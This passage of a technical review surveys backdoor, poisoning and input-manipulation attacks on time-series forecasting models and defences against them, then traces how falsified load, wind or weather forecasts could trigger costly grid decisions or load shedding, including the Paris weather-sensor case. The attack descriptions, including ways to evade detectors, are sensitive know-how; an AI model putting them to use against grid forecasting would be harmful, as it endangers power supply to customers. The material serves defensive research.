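| Data set | Clean error, no defence | Clean error, TimeGuard | Change | Attack error, no defence | Attack error, PDB | Attack error, TimeGuard |
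|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PEMS03 | 17.607 | 18.048 | +2.5% | 14.201 | 22.397 | 39.303 |
| Weather | 10.768 | 10.716 | −0.5% | 15.913 | 56.439 | 66.534 |
| ETTm1 | 1.114 | 1.268 | +13.8% | 0.805 | 1.422 | 1.443 |
| GBA | 30.640 | 33.328 | +8.8% | 35.036 | 46.280 | 67.650 |
| Exchange | 0.01585 | 0.01768 | +11.5% | 0.04982 | 0.11610 | 0.11911 |

The claim holds on PEMS03 and Weather but fails on the other three datasets, which include the only energy data and the only financial data. On ETTm1, the electricity transformer record, TimeGuard barely beats PDB on attack error, and both raise the clean error by about 14 percent. TimeGuard's remaining advantage there is that it needs no clean data. On GBA, it also took 3.5 times as long to train as an undefended model.

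A defender who doesn't know whether the data are poisoned loses some accuracy even when they are clean. On unpoisoned PEMS03 data, TimeGuard raised the average error by 1.8 percent. The paper gives 3.5 percent as the largest increase for any of the three models, but its figures for FEDformer, 15.68 and 16.70, differ by 6.5 percent.

A high attack error also doesn't prove that a defense worked, because a forecast can be far from both the attacker's pattern and the truth. Under BackTime on PEMS03, TimeGuard's attack error of 39.3 is near the 35.6 that Lin and colleagues measured for models without a backdoor, so the backdoor seems to be mostly gone. Under the fixed random trigger, the attack error was 104.7. The attacker's pattern stays close to the last real reading, so a forecast that far from it is probably badly wrong.

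The DRMGuard paper measures how far predictions on triggered inputs are from the correct answer, but Nguyen and colleagues do not measure this for TimeGuard. Their headline figure, a 1.96-fold gain over PDB, combines the attack errors for three attacks, and the random trigger accounts for about half of TimeGuard's total. Against BackTime alone, the gain is 1.75-fold.

### Attackers who know about TimeGuard

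Nguyen and colleagues also built a version of BackTime to evade TimeGuard. It trains the trigger generator to make the past easier to predict from the pattern and the poisoned windows less alike. On PEMS03, the attack error under TimeGuard fell from 39.3 to 30.6, and TimeGuard's score fell from 0.808 to 0.744. On SimpleTM, one of the three models, the attack error fell from 36.6 to 22.4, so the attack regained a good part of its effect.

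This attacker varied the triggers but kept a single target pattern, so TimeGuard still had some repetition to detect. Nguyen and colleagues acknowledge that a trigger and pattern resembling common clean data, such as a steady rise, would be harder to filter out. A rising pattern alone did not defeat TimeGuard on PEMS03, where the defense scored 0.834 against ordinary BackTime. They did not report testing TimeGuard against an attacker who knew about it and made both the trigger and the pattern resemble common data.

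The researchers tested TimeGuard against only part of the BadTime attack. They built BadTime's trigger, poisoned the PEMS03 data with it, and trained the models themselves. TimeGuard raised the attack error from 20.9 to 38.1, about the same as PDB's 37.9, and lowered the clean error from 21.7 to 19.3. But BadTime's attacker normally runs the training, so the victim has no chance to use TimeGuard. The paper's appendix leaves a full evaluation of this case to future work.

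## Defending against changed inputs

A model trained on clean data can still be attacked through its inputs. A defender can make the model less sensitive to small changes, look for altered inputs, repair them before forecasting, or prove a limit on how much the forecast can change.

### Training on attacked inputs

Adversarial training, which comes from work on image classifiers, puts an attack inside the training process:

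$$\min_\theta\ \text{average over examples of}\ \max_{\|\delta\|\le\epsilon}\big(f_\theta(x+\delta)-y\big)^2$$

For each example, the inner step usually uses FGSM or PGD to look for the input change that raises the error most. The outer step then adjusts the parameters θ so that the model predicts the true value y from the altered input.

The three-value linear model from earlier forecast 100.2 when the true value was 99. Its ordinary error is 1.2, and an attacker who can change each input by 1 can add up to 2.2, for a worst case of 3.4. A plain average of the three inputs predicts 97.7. Its ordinary error is 1.3, but the same attacker can add only 1.0, for a worst case of 2.3. On this example, adversarial training would select the average despite its larger ordinary error.

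In *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Multivariate Time-Series Forecasting*, Krishan, Mohapatra and Sengupta (2024) tested adversarial training on an LSTM that predicts a household's average daily power use. The BIM attack raised the model's RMSE from 0.076 to 0.291, averaged over five limits on the size of the input change. Adding attacked examples to the training data reduced the RMSE under attack to 0.095. They repeated the test on a model that predicts how many days remain before a hard disk fails.

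The defence reportedly cut the error by 72.41 percent on the electricity data and 94.81 percent on the hard-disk data. Both figures match the result of comparing the original model under attack with the hardened model on clean data. When both models are under attack, the reduction falls to 67 percent on the electricity data and hardly changes on the hard-disk data. But the hardened hard-disk model had a lower error under attack (0.013) than the original had on clean data (0.072). The original was probably undertrained, so much of this gain has little to do with attacks.

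The tests used the same kinds of attack as the training. Krishan and colleagues don't say whether they computed new attacks against the retrained models. Attacks built on one forecaster often fail on another, so a retrained model can seem robust to old attacks simply because it is a different model.

A second method, which disturbs the gradients inside the network during training, sometimes made predictions less accurate. Under the weakest FGSM attack on the hard-disk data, its RMSE was at least 0.142, compared with 0.124 for the undefended model.

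### Attackers limited by an alarm

Anand and Pappas (2026), in *Adversarial Robustness of Deep State Space Models for Forecasting*, constrain the attacker with a detector's alarm instead of a limit on the size of the changes. The attacker knows the model, the detector and its threshold, and enlarges the changes until any further increase would set off the alarm. The forecaster is a state-space model, which keeps a running summary of the series and updates it at every time step.

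Anand and Pappas report that this training made the model about 10 percent more robust on electricity data than training with a size limit, measured by error per unit of input change. Its total error under attack was higher, at 225 compared with 154, because the alarm let larger changes through. They do not report the undefended model's error under attack on electricity data, but they do for three other data sets.

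| Data set | Clean error, before | Clean error, after | Attacked error, before | Attacked error, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| San Francisco traffic | 0.0121 | 0.0127 | 0.0692 | 0.0655 |
| River flow | 10.62 | 7.35 | 12.06 | 10.10 |
| US births | 379.1 | 366.1 | 380.3 | 367.2 |

Error under attack fell by 3 to 16 percent, but robustness clearly improved only on the traffic data, where error on clean inputs rose by 6 percent. On the river data, error on clean inputs fell by more than error under attack, so the attack raised the error by more after training than before. On the births data, the attack had almost no effect before or after training.

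A much simpler attack was far stronger than the gradient attack. It multiplies the whole input window by one factor, chosen to stay just under the alarm threshold. Against an undefended births model with a different alarm, it raised the error to 922, compared with 380 under the gradient attack. The simple attack needs no access to the model, but the tested version used the true future values to choose the factor. A model trained only on the gradient attack may have no protection against the simple one.

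### Penalizing sensitivity

Nguyen and Raff used random changes in 2018 instead of an attack. Their training loss adds a penalty for outputs that move too much:

$$(y-f(x))^2+\lambda\,\mathbb{E}_{\Delta}\big[(f(x)-f(x+\Delta))^2\big]$$

Here Δ is a random change within a size limit, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. A model that always gave the same output would incur no penalty, but it would be useless. Nguyen and Raff therefore ignore any movement in the output smaller than the difference between the example's true value and that of its nearest neighbour in the training data. If two similar houses sold for prices $2,000 apart, a movement of $1,500 incurs no penalty, but one of $5,000 does.

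On Boston house prices, the penalty cut the mean squared error under PGD from 48.9 to 25.0, with almost no change on clean data. On CT scans, it cut the error under attack from 522 to 321 but raised the error on clean data from 94 to 145. The error under attack fell most on the murder data, from 2,010 to 287, but the error on clean data also fell, from 1,840 to 252, so most of that gain came from a better fit. The penalty made little difference on one of the two ship-engine measures.

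The attacker in these tests knew the defended model's weights and training data. Nguyen and Raff also gave the defender an advantage by assuming that the size of the attack was known and tuning the penalty to reduce the error under PGD. Random changes are a weak substitute for an attack when the input window is long, because their effects mostly cancel out.

### Detecting altered inputs

*Keep the Lights On, Keep the Lengths in Check* proposes a detector for forecasters that companies rent through an online service and can't retrain. The detector relies on these models' ability to accept windows of different lengths. The simplest version splits the window into odd- and even-numbered readings, forecasts from each half, and measures the correlation between the two forecasts. The forecasts should be similar for ordinary data but disagree for attacked data, because the attacker tuned the changes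 to work together across the full window. The defender sets the alarm threshold using only clean data.

The researchers tested the detector with TimeGPT, Time-LLM and TimesFM on three energy data sets. In the main tests, it missed between 0 and 8.7 percent of black-box attacks and raised false alarms on 0 to 7.2 percent of clean windows. On one set of load data, it missed at most 1 percent of white-box attacks on TimesFM and raised false alarms on 3.9 percent of clean windows, or nearly one a day for a forecast that updates every hour. The results are imprecise because each test used only 66 to 134 clean windows.

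None of these attacks took the detector into account. The researchers describe one as adaptive because it altered only 40 percent of the readings, and the detector caught 99 percent of those attempts. But altering fewer readings requires larger changes to each, which may make them easier to detect. An attacker who knew of the detector could look for changes that work on the full window and on both halves at once. The defender can make this harder, but not impossible, by choosing the split at random.

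Correlation also does not depend on the forecasts' levels. An attack that raised one or both half-window forecasts by 500 megawatts throughout would not change their correlation. In one test, comparing the forecasts by Euclidean distance instead reduced the share of missed attacks from 6.8 to 1.0 percent, although an equal rise in both would not change the distance either.

A pretrained forecaster can also be the detector. Anand, Nguyen and Pappas (2026), in *Attack Detection using Time Series Foundation Models*, use TimesFM to predict each sensor's next reading and combine the errors into one number:

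$$g=r^{\top}\Sigma^{-1}r$$

Here r is the list of differences between the readings and the predictions, and Σ is the covariance of r on clean data. With a single sensor, g is the squared error divided by its usual variance, so an error three times the usual size gives g = 9.

In one simulation, a small power grid had 34 sensors and an existing detector based on the grid's physical equations. The attacker knew those equations and designed changes to evade the detector, which raised no alarms. TimesFM detected the attack in all ten trials.

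The attacker in that test did not know about TimesFM. In a smaller test on a simulated spring with one sensor, the attacker could query the TimesFM detector and tried to evade both. The error the attacker could cause fell from 0.637 to 0.007. However, the test had only ten trials, and the attacker had only 20 rounds to refine each attack.

### Repairing the input

Detecting an attack still leaves the operator without a forecast, so Shi, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Detect, Repair and Audit*, also repair suspicious windows of electricity data. Their detector uses six small models to score each window on different kinds of evidence, such as the time of day or the shape of the forecast. A seventh model combines the scores to accept or reject the window. They train all seven together by reinforcement learning, with penalties for missed attacks, false alarms and delay.

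The repair uses a wavelet transform, which separates a series into a slow trend and several levels of finer detail. With the simplest wavelet, the readings 100 and 110 become an average of 105 and a detail of 5, which is half the difference between the readings. Shrinking the detail by 3 leaves 2, so the repaired readings are 103 and 107. Shi and colleagues search the same customer's history for the clean window most similar to the suspicious one, then choose the amount of shrinking that brings the suspicious window closest to it. If the best match is too different, the system skips the repair and uses a persistence forecast, which carries recent values forward.

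The best version of the detector had an F1 score above 0.91 on all three data sets under both attacks. Other versions scored as low as 0.78. Half the test windows were attacked, so a detector that rejected every window would have scored 0.67. Reinforcement learning added little, since the detector scored 0.965 with it and 0.951 with an ordinary neural network trained to combine the same evidence.

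Repair reduced the distortion of the inputs by 35 to 83 percent. Shi and colleagues measure distortion as the squared distance from the clean window divided by the clean window's variation, so a flat line at the clean window's average would score 1. On the two regional data sets, attacked windows scored between 2.4 and 11.5 and repaired ones between 1.6 and 1.9, so even the repaired windows were further from the clean ones than a flat line would have been. The attacks also changed the inputs heavily, which probably made them easier to detect.

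Shi and colleagues assume an attacker who understands how the defence works but doesn't know its settings. However, the two attacks they tested were not designed to evade the defence, and they trained the detector on examples of both. An attacker who knew that the defence used wavelets could try to evade it by slowly shifting the level of the series, because shrinking the detail doesn't change the trend.

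Detection and repair took 8 milliseconds on average and 14.5 at worst, within the 16 milliseconds that Shi and colleagues allow for a local control center. The system also keeps an audit trail. It gives each window an identification number and stores with it the detector's scores, the clean window used for the repair, the forecasts before and after the repair, and any action by the operator. This lets an investigator trace a bad market bid to a particular set of readings.

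A language model helps with a related task, searching device logs for attacks. In a test on a simulated grid, it found 14 of 18 attacks and raised five false alarms in 30 days. It has to cite a real log entry for each alarm, and a person makes the final decision.

### When a real shock looks like an attack

All these defences treat departures from the usual pattern as suspicious, but a cold snap also causes such a departure. Electric heating pushes demand far above the level expected from the past week, possibly within hours and across many meters at once. An attacker who falsified the meters could produce the same numbers. A detector that uses only the demand record can't distinguish the two cases, and the record contains few earlier cold snaps for comparison.

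In a stress test by Shi and colleagues, repair worked less well during rare events. In normal conditions, the system found a close enough match for 94 percent of the windows that the detector rejected, and the repair made the forecast noticeably worse in 2.1 percent of repaired cases. In windows with rare events, it found a match for only 55 percent, and the repair made the forecast noticeably worse in 9.7 percent of repaired cases. During a cold snap, a harmful repair could smooth away a real peak when the grid has little power to spare.

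Anand and colleagues add a new reading to the TimesFM detector's history only if there is no alarm, so that false data can't affect later predictions. But after a real jump in demand, the history would stay at the old level, and the alarms might continue until somebody reset it. Adversarial training and sensitivity penalties carry a less obvious risk, because a model that reacts less to false readings may also react less to real ones.

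Independent data are the best way to tell a real shock from an attack. A cold snap also appears in other vendors' temperature readings and in power plant output, which has to match demand plus losses. An attacker who falsified only the demand record would not change either of these.

### Guarantees from random noise

A guarantee holds even if the attacker knows everything about the defence, as long as the input change stays within a stated size. The usual way to obtain one is randomized smoothing.

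Suppose a model's output always lies between a and b, and the noise on each input is Gaussian with standard deviation σ. The smoothed forecast is the average over noisy inputs:

$$g(x)=\mathbb{E}[f(x+e)],\qquad e\sim\mathcal N(0,\sigma^2 I)$$

An attacker who changes the input by δ, with Euclidean size r, moves the center of the noise from x to x + δ, which makes some noisy inputs more likely and others less likely. The average output rises most if the model outputs b wherever the likelihood increased and a everywhere else.

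The likelihood has increased at every point closer to x + δ than to x. The boundary lies halfway between the two centers, at a distance of r/2 from each. If Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, the noise lands on the far side with probability Φ(r/2σ) after the attack and 1 − Φ(r/2σ) before it. The difference between these probabilities, multiplied by the output range, gives the limit:

$$|g(x+\delta)-g(x)|\le (b-a)\left(2\,\Phi\!\left(\frac{r}{2\sigma}\right)-1\right)$$

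If a town's load forecast always lies within a 100-megawatt range, and σ = 10 and r = 2, the limit is 100 × (2 × 0.5398 − 1), or about 8 megawatts.

Using the median of the noisy forecasts instead of the average removes the need for a fixed output range. Chiang and colleagues used the median this way for object detection in 2020. Moving the center of the noise by r can raise an event's probability from p to at most Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) + r/σ), so the new median must lie between the old percentiles Φ(−r/σ) and Φ(r/σ). In the example, these are the 42nd and 58th percentiles, and a few extreme forecasts have little effect on them.

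Zhang and Frank stay with the average but use more information about the model. The formula described earlier uses C, the variance of the noisy forecasts. The certificates they published in July 2026 add G, the gradient of the smoothed forecast, and limit its movement to

$$\sqrt{C-\sigma^2\|G\|^2}\,\sqrt{e^{r^2/\sigma^2}-1-r^2/\sigma^2}+r\|G\|$$

The last term is how far the forecast would move if the model were linear, and the first term allows for any curvature. The table compares the limits in megawatts for σ = 10, assuming that the noisy forecasts have a standard deviation of 5 and the gradient has a size of 0.3. In the last column, the attacker shifts every reading in a 168-hour window by 1 megawatt, so r is about 13.

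| Method and information used | r = 2 | r = 13 |
|---|---|---|
| Average, output range of 100 MW | 8.0 | 48 |
| Average, variance | 1.0 | 10.4 |
| Average, variance and gradient | 0.7 | 10.4 |
| Median, normally distributed forecasts | 1.0 | 6.5 |

The gradient helps against the smaller attack but not the larger one. A Euclidean guarantee also weakens quickly over a long window. In the last column, a change of only 1 megawatt per reading makes the simplest limit almost useless.

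Zhang and Frank tested their certificates on images, not time series. One task was to estimate how far a handwritten digit had been rotated, with a tolerance of 10 degrees. Their tightest certificate, which also uses the mean and the output range, guaranteed an average radius of 0.210. Alpha-smoothing, an earlier method that drops the most extreme outputs before averaging, guaranteed 0.120. When the task was to estimate people's ages from photographs, with a tolerance of six years, the radii were 2.15 for their certificate and 0.82 for alpha-smoothing.

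This method requires a lot of computation. The age test, for example, needed 5,000 noisy copies of each photograph. The model also has to work well on noisy inputs, and more noise can blur real peaks.

The certificates can fail in practice, because the variance and gradient are estimated from a limited number of noisy copies. In a check on 100 digits, PGD found attacks inside the guaranteed radius for two. For most of the others, it needed a change two to five times the radius.

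## Energy: from a wrong load or wind forecast to a costly grid decision

A grid operator has to match supply to demand at every moment, but many power plants take hours to start. In day-ahead commitment, the operator therefore uses forecasts for each hour of the next day to choose which plants will run. In real-time balancing, it adjusts their output every few minutes to match actual demand.

The operator also forecasts wind and solar output, which depends on the weather, subtracts it from expected demand, and schedules other plants to supply the rest. A wind forecast that is 1,000 megawatts too high leaves the same shortfall as a demand forecast that is 1,000 megawatts too low. Price forecasts affect the grid less directly. Owners of plants and batteries use them to decide when to sell power and when to store it.

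### The cost of forecasting too little

Suppose a small grid has two plants, each producing 40 to 100 megawatts when running. Plant A is already on and costs $40 per megawatt-hour. Plant B costs $60 per megawatt-hour plus $2,000 to start, and the operator has to decide the day before whether to start it. Demand over four hours will be 80, 90, 120 and 90 megawatts. If power runs short, the operator can buy more from a neighbouring grid at $1,000 per megawatt-hour.

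| Forecast | Plant B runs in | Emergency purchase | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | Hour 3 | None | $18,000 |
| 20 MW too high in every hour | Hours 2 to 4 | None | $19,600 |
| 20 MW too low in every hour | No hour | 20 MWh | $34,400 |

The two errors are the same size, but the low forecast adds $16,400 to the cost and the high one adds only $1,600. If the neighbour has nothing to sell, the operator has to disconnect customers using 20 megawatts, a step engineers call load shedding.

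Operators guard against this by scheduling more capacity than the forecast requires. With a 3 percent reserve, the operator needs 103 megawatts of capacity to cover the low forecast of 100 megawatts for hour 3, so it starts plant B after all. But an attacker who lowered that forecast by 23 megawatts instead of 20 would keep plant B off despite the reserve.

A forecast can also misjudge how fast load will change. Power plants can increase their output only at a limited rate, so if a forecast understates how steeply load will rise in the morning, the plants already running may not keep up, even if their total capacity is sufficient.

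### False temperatures

Weather forecasts are an obvious entry point for attackers because operators usually get them from outside companies. Chen, Tan and Zhang (2019), in *Exploiting Vulnerabilities of Load Forecasting Through Adversarial Attacks*, tested such an attack on three neural networks that predict Swiss electricity demand. The networks' inputs were past demand, calendar data and temperature forecasts for cities such as Zurich and Basel. The attacker didn't know the networks' parameters and could change only the temperatures, by at most 4°F (2.2°C).

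With correct temperatures, the average forecast error was 1.5 to 1.7 percent. It rose to 11.7–13.1 percent when the attacker estimated gradients by querying the target network, and to 9.0–12.7 percent when the attacker computed the temperature changes on a substitute network. The substitute had learned from exactly the same data as the target, and Chen and colleagues note that training it on different data could weaken the attack.

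Even when the attack could change temperatures by at most 1 degree Fahrenheit, it moved the forecast by more than 500 megawatts in some hours, or 5 to 8 percent of Swiss demand. Real demand is unlikely to be that sensitive. PJM's figure of 2,600 megawatts per degree is less than 2 percent of its demand on a hot day. So the attack, which can raise some temperatures and lower others, probably finds a combination that the network handles badly rather than just making the day look slightly warmer.

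Chen and colleagues simulated the effect of the false forecasts on a grid with seven generators and a 3 percent reserve. The generators could produce 11,900 megawatts in total, well above the usual demand of 6,500 to 9,500. When the forecasts were too low, the grid had to shed load on 19 of 70 days with the substitute attack and on 22 with the query attack, because too many generators were off. In one example, the operator had left a 1,500-megawatt generator out of the schedule.

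The running generators also failed to follow a rise in demand on 63 of the 70 days and a fall on 60. The paper doesn't report the same counts for correct temperatures, so some of the failures may be unrelated to the attack.

Forecasts that were too high only raised costs. In a separate three-week test, small changes to the temperature inputs added little cost, mostly from starting extra generators. Larger changes sometimes led the operator to choose a completely different generator schedule. On some days, the extra cost reached four to five times the normal hourly operating cost of $72,000, or roughly a fifth of a normal day's cost.

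Chen, Tan and colleagues (2019) added power lines in a follow-up, *Vulnerabilities of Power System Operations to Load Forecasting Data Injection Attacks*, which used the Swiss data on two standard test grids with 14 and 118 buses, the points where lines, generators and customers connect. Both grids had more than 1.5 times the capacity needed for the year's highest demand, and correct forecasts never led to load shedding. On the smaller grid, an attacker who knew the layout and could change temperatures by 5 degrees Fahrenheit caused load shedding on more than 100 of 122 days. Falsifying the forecast for a single bus was enough on more than 40 days. An attacker who picked buses at random could also cause load shedding but had to falsify more forecasts.

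Knowing the grid's layout helps an attacker because power has to reach customers over lines with limited capacity. If a false local forecast leaves the wrong generator off, the rest of the grid may have plenty of power but no line with room to carry it. Chen and colleagues show one day on the 118-bus grid when a few false local forecasts overloaded several lines and left some customers without power.

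Both simulations fix the list of running plants a day ahead and disconnect customers whenever those plants fall short. They include no fast-starting plants, imports or updated forecasts. In reality, Switzerland gets more than half of its electricity from hydropower, much of which can start within minutes, and it trades power with all its large neighbours. The results are therefore better evidence of how bad a day-ahead schedule can get than of how often customers would lose power.

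### Wind farms and weather maps

In 2023, researchers attacked two kinds of wind-power forecaster, with very different results. The first was an LSTM that predicts a single wind farm's output for the next eight hours from the past 12 hours of output and a wind-speed forecast for the site. The second was a convolutional network that predicts wind power for the whole of Germany from weather maps. For every hour it predicts, it uses five maps, each containing 8,500 wind speeds.

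The attacker had full knowledge of both models and could change any wind speed by up to about 0.5 metres per second. The researchers chose this limit because such a change should never move a typical turbine's output by more than 10 percent of its maximum.

The single-farm model's RMSE rose from 12.9 to 15.3 percent of installed capacity, and the national model's rose from 5.2 to 46.2 percent. With Germany's 63.9 gigawatts of installed wind capacity in 2021, the national model's error would rise from about 3 gigawatts to about 30. Random noise of the same size had little effect on either model.

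The likely reason is that the national model takes 42,500 wind speeds as input for each hour it predicts, and many tiny changes can add up, as they did in the 168-hour linear model earlier. An attacker would need to alter whole weather maps, which is realistic for someone who controls the map supplier's files but not for someone who only has access to a single weather station.

The researchers also proposed a robustness score for attacks that aim at a chosen forecast. It combines two numbers:

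$$P=\min\!\left(e^{\,1-E_{\text{attacked}}/E_{\text{clean}}},\,1\right)\qquad D=\min\!\left(e^{\,1-T_{\text{clean}}/T_{\text{attacked}}},\,1\right)$$

E is the forecast's root-mean-square error (RMSE), and T is its distance from the attacker's target. P is 1 if the attack doesn't increase E and 0.37 if it doubles E. D is 1 if the attack brings the forecast no closer to the target and 0.37 if it halves T. The total score, 2PD/(P + D), is low if either P or D is low.

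The single-farm model scored at least 0.86 on each of four target curves, including a steady rise and a zigzag, while the national model scored at most 0.01. Training on attacked inputs raised the national model's scores above 0.69, but its error on correct inputs grew from 5.2 to 6.2 percent of capacity.

Because the score P depends on the ratio of two errors, it penalizes accurate models heavily. A model whose error grows from 1 to 3 percent of capacity gets a P of 0.14, while one whose error grows from 10 to 15 percent gets 0.61, although the second attack adds more error in megawatts. This penalty doesn't explain the result above, because the national model also had by far the larger absolute error under attack. P also ignores the direction of the error, although forecasting too much wind is usually more dangerous for a grid operator than forecasting too little.

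An attacker could also target the weather forecasts used to predict load and wind power. In 2025 researchers attacked the type of AI model behind GenCast, Google DeepMind's weather forecaster, and made it predict hurricanes and heat waves that were not coming. They altered less than 0.1 percent of the measurements, about as much as one weather satellite supplies.

### Restoring power after a blackout

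After a blackout, operators reconnect customers in stages, and they need to know how much demand each stage will add. Reconnected customers draw more than usual at first, because their heaters and refrigerators all start together. Chao, Ma and Zhang (2025), in *Cyber Resilience Assessment of Unbalanced Distribution System Restoration*, model this as

$$P(t)=P_0\left(1+a\,e^{-(t-t_0)/\tau}\right)$$

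where P₀ is normal demand and t₀ the time of reconnection. For homes in the morning, a is 1.33 and τ is 11.5 minutes. A street that normally uses 100 kilowatts would draw 233 at first and about 149 after 11.5 minutes.

Chao and colleagues simulated a local network with 123 buses that had split into four microgrids, small grids that run on their own. Out of 72 hours of weather readings, the attacker changed only the few values that most affected the demand forecast. Chao and colleagues then made a restoration plan from the false forecast and checked whether it would work with the true demand.

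| Microgrid | Fewest changed values that made the plan fail | Demand left without power |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | No failure found | 0% |
| 2 | 6 | 21.6% |
| 3 | 8 | 1.2% |
| 4 | 4 | 81.0% |

The plans failed because each microgrid relies on one source to keep it stable, and after the first stage this source can raise its output only by a limited step. The false forecasts didn't change the order in which the operator reconnected customers. Microgrid 1 avoided this failure because the operator restored its attacked bus in the first stage, when the stabilizing source could still adjust its output enough.

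In a run with eight changed values, microgrid 4 failed when the plan expected 2,822 kilowatts of demand and the true figure was 2,844, a difference of 0.8 percent. Ordinary forecasts often miss by more. Chao and colleagues assume that the forecast is accurate apart from the attack, so their test can't show how many of these plans would have failed from ordinary forecast error alone. The plans seem to have had so little slack that the small error added by the attack was enough to make them fail.

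The proposed remedy is for other sources to supply more of the load in the early stages, so that the stabilizing source keeps some capacity for surprises later. This would also help against forecast errors that no attacker caused.

### Choosing the most expensive mistake

The attacks described so far push a forecast up, down or towards a curve, and whether that causes harm is largely a matter of chance. In June 2026 a different group, Chen and colleagues, presented a backdoor called GridTroj. They chose its target pattern to make the resulting grid decision costly, and tested it on four simulated local networks with solar and wind power.

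The table shows the average gap between the operator's decision and the best possible one. A gap of 0.5 means the result is 50 percent worse than with perfect foresight.

| Task | No attack | BackTime | GridTroj |
|---|---|---|---|
| Voltage control | 0.110 | 0.462 | 0.873 |
| Scheduling power and storage | 0.013 | 0.133 | 0.185 |
| Scheduling with electric cars | 0.031 | 0.172 | 0.278 |

GridTroj did the most harm in all three tasks. When Chen and colleagues replaced its cost-based choices with BackTime's simpler target, the gap in voltage control fell from 0.873 to 0.522. So most of GridTroj's lead over BackTime comes from choosing a more harmful error rather than from planting it better.

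In the voltage task, the gap includes both power lost in the lines and penalties for voltages outside the permitted range, so a gap of 0.873 doesn't mean an 87 percent higher electricity bill. Actual voltages left the range 0.8 percent of the time under GridTroj, compared with 0.1 percent without an attack.

Chen and colleagues also tested an input attack designed to raise costs, and its gap in voltage control was 0.289. This result isn't a fair basis for concluding that backdoors are more dangerous, because the input attack was run against an LSTM and the backdoors against a newer transformer.

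On one simulated day, the backdoored model predicted too much solar power, so the operator didn't charge the batteries enough beforehand. In the evening the network had to buy power at peak prices and cut back electric car charging. The voltage-control settings on a transformer and a capacitor bank didn't change. The attack mainly costs money and annoys drivers if the network can limit car charging, but without that option the scheduling software found no workable solution.

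GridTroj requires a lot of access. As with BackTime, the attacker must tamper with the training data and later with the live inputs. The attacker must also see how the operator's scheduling software responds to different forecasts, which few outsiders could do.

### Poisoning the optimiser

Neural networks may also take over part of the balancing decision. Operators solve a problem called optimal power flow, often every 15 minutes, to find the combination of plant outputs that meets demand at the lowest cost without overloading any line. A neural network trained on solved examples can give an answer much faster than conventional software. It is also a regression model, since it predicts plant outputs from demand.

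Agah, Li and Mohammadi (2025), in *Impact of Data Poisoning Attacks on Feasibility and Optimality*, poisoned three such networks on a simulated 200-bus grid. The networks handle physical limits differently. The penalty method penalizes violations during training but can't rule them out. DC3 produces an initial answer and corrects it in small steps. LOOP-LC converts every answer into one that obeys the limits.

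| Design | Cost gap, clean | Cost gap, poisoned | Distance from a workable answer, clean | Distance from a workable answer, poisoned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Penalty | 0.114 | 2.204 | 0.06 | 29.95 |
| DC3 | 0.017 | 2.773 | 0.10 | 33.26 |
| LOOP-LC | 0.038 | 0.110 | 0 | 0 |

DC3 was the most accurate design on clean data and the least accurate after poisoning. LOOP-LC always stayed within the limits, because the part of the method that enforces them comes from the grid's equations, which the attacker's data can't change. Poisoning still made its answers worse and about tripled its cost gap.

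The attack could change each demand value in the training data by up to 75 percent, and the attacker knew the data and roughly how the network was structured. Agah and colleagues argue that such changes would be hard to notice because most of the values were small. They seem to overstate the difficulty. In this simplified version of the problem, total generation has to equal total demand, so if the stored examples include the solver's original answers, adding up generation and demand would reveal the mismatch. An operator could also run the conventional software on a sample of cases and compare the results.

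### The Paris temperature sensor

All the attacks above took place on researchers' computers. In April 2026 somebody may have falsified a real weather reading, though apparently to win bets and not to mislead grid operators.

Polymarket, a website for betting on future events, was using a weather station at Charles de Gaulle airport to settle bets on the day's highest temperature in Paris. On the evening of 6 April, the reading jumped by about 4 degrees Celsius. On 15 April, it rose from 16.9 to 21.9 degrees within 12 minutes, and humidity fell sharply at about the same time, according to a Bloomberg report in The Straits Times, *France probes weather data glitch after surge in Polymarket bets*. Bets on the two days totalled about $1.4 million, with each day drawing more than twice the usual amount. One trader made more than $21,000 on the second day by betting that the high would not be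 18 degrees.

No neighbouring station recorded similar jumps, according to Ta Nea's *Polymarket* (2026). Traders and independent meteorologists noticed the jumps and raised the alarm. One of them was Ruben Hallali, whose company certifies weather insurance that uses the same station. Météo-France, the national weather service, inspected the equipment and filed a complaint with the airport police.

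On 23 April, Kennedy, Courbebaisse and Baudier Kim (2026) reported in *France investigates suspected tampering with weather sensors after Polymarket bets* that an investigation was under way and that nobody had confirmed the cause. Some weather enthusiasts suspected that someone had used a battery-powered hairdryer. The April reports name no suspect and mention no charges. According to Ta Nea, French law allows up to seven years in prison for this kind of tampering.

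The bets depended on the temperature reading itself, so the case involves no attack on a forecasting model. If the suspicion is right, a person with a modest financial motive could tamper with an input that pilots, insurers and forecasters trust. The second jump was 9 degrees Fahrenheit, more than twice the largest change allowed in the main Swiss tests. But it lasted only minutes and affected one station, while the Swiss attacker changed temperature forecasts for several cities over many hours.

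Polymarket has since switched to a sensor at Le Bourget, another Paris airport, as Allyn (2026) reported for NPR. The bets still depend on a single station, so the switch does not solve the problem.

### Reserves, operators and plausibility checks

A real grid has several protections that the simulations leave out or keep small. Reserves are the simplest. In the California forecast from the first section, operating reserves add 6.2 percent to the evening peak, about twice the margin in the Swiss simulations. That would cover many ordinary forecast errors, but not one of 9 to 13 percent at the peak. Reserves are also meant for sudden failures, so an operator who uses them to cover a bad forecast has less left if a large plant breaks down the same evening.

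Operators also have some time to respond. PJM updates its forecast hourly and makes manual corrections, so an error of 10 percent in the day-ahead forecast would start to show the next morning, hours before the evening peak. That may be too late to start the slowest plants, but not to use gas turbines, hydropower or imports. An attacker who wanted to hide the error would also have to falsify the demand readings.

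Using several suppliers of weather data only partly limits the damage from any one of them. If PJM's three vendors had equal weights and an attacker lowered one vendor's temperatures by 4 degrees Fahrenheit, the average would fall by 1.3 degrees. At 2,600 megawatts per degree, the demand forecast for a hot day would be about 3,500 megawatts too low. This error is a little over 2 percent of PJM's demand on such a day, which is within the range PJM normally aims for. A dispatcher might not notice the error in the demand forecast but could notice that one vendor disagreed with the other two.

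Comparing sources also exposed the Paris readings, and physical knowledge can expose manipulated data within a single data set. Chen and colleagues found that BackTime and BadTime sometimes produced impossible patterns on their grid data, such as solar power at night or wind power that didn't fit the wind speed. A simple rule would catch these. GridTroj produced almost none, so such rules mainly stop attackers who know little about power systems.

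Large grids have most of these protections. A microgrid restarting after a blackout may have only one source to keep it stable and no neighbouring grid to buy electricity from, so a much smaller forecasting error can leave its customers without power.

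## Finance: price forecasts, trading and lending

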